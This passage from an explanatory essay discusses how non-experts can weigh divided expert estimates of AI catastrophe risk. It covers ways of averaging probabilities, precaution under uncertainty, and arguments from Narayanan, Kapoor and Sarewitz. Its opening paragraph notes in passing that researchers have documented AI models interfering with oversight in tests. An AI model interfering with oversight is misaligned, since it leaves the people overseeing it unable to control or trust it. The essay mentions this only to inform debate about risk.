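Some of Biddle and Leuschner's conditions might apply. If the sceptics are wrong, the consequences could be extreme, and AI companies would bear much of the cost of needless restrictions, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. But there is no accepted claim about the probability of catastrophe and no established method of estimating it, so neither LeCun's figure nor Yampolskiy's 99% contradicts an accepted claim or violates an established method. The label would better fit someone who insisted that no AI model had ever interfered with oversight in a test, because researchers have documented cases.

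A lack of consensus doesn't refute the warnings either. Miller stresses in the first paper that a claim may be true and well supported even when no consensus backs it. Without a consensus, outsiders only lose one reason to believe the claim. Someone who dismisses Hinton because the field is divided would have dismissed Marshall too. That comparison doesn't show that Hinton is right, since many minority theories fail and few people remember them.

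### Combining experts' probabilities

If experts give different probabilities, an outsider might try to combine them into one. The simplest method is to average them. Another is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The outsider converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, where n is the number of experts, and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose half the experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and half at 20%. The plain average is about 10%. As odds, the two estimates are 1 to 999 and 1 to 4. The square root of 999 × 4 is about 63, so the geometric mean of the odds is 1 to 63, or 1.6%. The second row below shows the result if the sceptics say one in a million instead of one in a thousand, and the third shows a near-consensus.

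| Experts' answers | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Half say 0.1%, half say 20% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Half say 0.0001%, half say 20% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 97 say 99%, three say 10% | 96% | 99% |

Both methods lead to the same practical conclusion when experts nearly agree, but when experts are widely split, the choice of method changes the answer by a factor of six, or 200 in the more extreme case. A person could therefore accept every expert's estimate and still make the risk look alarming or small by choosing one method over the other.

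The better method depends on why the experts disagree. If one group has the right model of the world, the other is badly wrong, and an outsider can't tell which is which, then the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%, and the plain average is correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if every expert is reading the same evidence imprecisely, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. It also stays consistent when new evidence arrives. A finding that doubles every expert's odds doubles the combined odds too, which is not true of the plain average.

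The geometric mean is a poor choice if people can't express small probabilities accurately. Changing one of two answers from one in a thousand to one in a million hardly affects the plain average but lowers the geometric mean about thirtyfold, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The plain average is instead sensitive to very high answers.

Both methods can also be wrong when experts have separate evidence. In the earlier example, two independent experts each had evidence that justified a probability of 75%, and their combined evidence justified 90%. Either kind of average would give 75%. Combining estimates well therefore requires knowing how the experts reached them. When that is unclear, as it is for AI catastrophe, reporting the spread is more honest than reporting a single combined figure.

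### Acting before experts agree

People often act on a danger before they are convinced it is real. Biddle and Leuschner draw on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that the evidence needed to accept a claim depends on how serious a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want far stronger evidence that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

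Climate policy began without scientific certainty. When governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, the IPCC had said in its latest full assessment that the warming so far could be largely natural. Governments still agreed in the convention that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a "lack of full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to postpone measures. This precautionary principle rules out waiting for proof, but it doesn't specify how plausible a threat must be or how much to spend on preventing it.

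Non-experts can use expected loss to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of human extinction by a tenth, in a world of 8 billion people. If the risk is 10%, the rule saves 80 million lives on average. At 1.6% it saves about 13 million, and at 0.1% it saves 800,000. Even at the sceptics' figure, the rule would be worth a large cost, so both groups could support it without agreeing on the risk.

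The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify almost any measure if the disaster is large enough, however small or poorly founded the probability. A rule might also create danger, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If a rule raised the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the added risk would cancel the rule's whole benefit under the sceptics' estimate but only a hundredth of it under the 10% estimate. The size of the risk therefore matters most for measures with dangerous side effects.

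Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. No past cases are similar enough to base an estimate on, and there is no tested theory to derive one from, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Because extinction is a one-off event, nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are useful across a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones. Better cyberdefence, for example, protects people from human criminals as well as from AI agents.

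This is a sensible way to choose the first measures, and it explains why opponents in the AI debate can agree on transparency and outside audits. It works less well for a measure that is justified only if the risk is high, such as a ban on superintelligence. Someone who rejects the ban because the probability estimates are unreliable is still treating the risk as low enough to accept. If Hinton is right, the measures that everyone can support may be too weak. A government can partly avoid this problem by building tools that could slow development and deciding later whether to use them.

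### Disputes that more research may not settle

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argues that further research often makes these choices harder, because studies of complex problems produce so many legitimate findings that each side can assemble a scientific case for what it already values. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity".

He compares such disputes to the 2000 US presidential election. George W. Bush won Florida by a certified margin of 537 votes, while machines had failed to record a valid vote on more than 175,000 ballots. An unofficial recount later found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. Counting more carefully would not have shown which criteria to use. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without establishing the true total, and most people accepted the result.

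Scientists' training can also influence which dangers they notice. In 2001, two ecologists reported that genes from modified corn had spread into native Mexican varieties. Researchers who engineered plants attacked their methods, while an ecologist who studied gene flow thought half of their paper was well supported. Sarewitz suggests that plant engineers were used to controlling individual organisms, while ecologists were used to unpredictable effects across ecosystems. Economists and natural scientists differed in a similar way over the damage from warming.

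In 2004, contrarians still relied on the satellite record, which showed less warming than thermometers on the ground. Sarewitz predicted that resolving the difference would not settle the political dispute, and the dispute did continue after the satellite record was corrected in 2005. But the evidence limited what people could plausibly argue, and the EPA did not rely on the contrarian report when it repealed the endangerment finding.

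Sarewitz concludes that people must first settle their differences over values through politics, and that science can help only afterwards. Even if a 2% chance of AI catastrophe were proven, people would still disagree about whether to delay new medicines to reduce it. A legislature could follow Sarewitz's advice by deciding in advance how much risk would justify slowing AI development, much as regulators set safety targets for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers can test an aircraft's parts and study past failures to see whether it meets its target, but nobody yet has a comparable way to measure the risk of an AI catastrophe.
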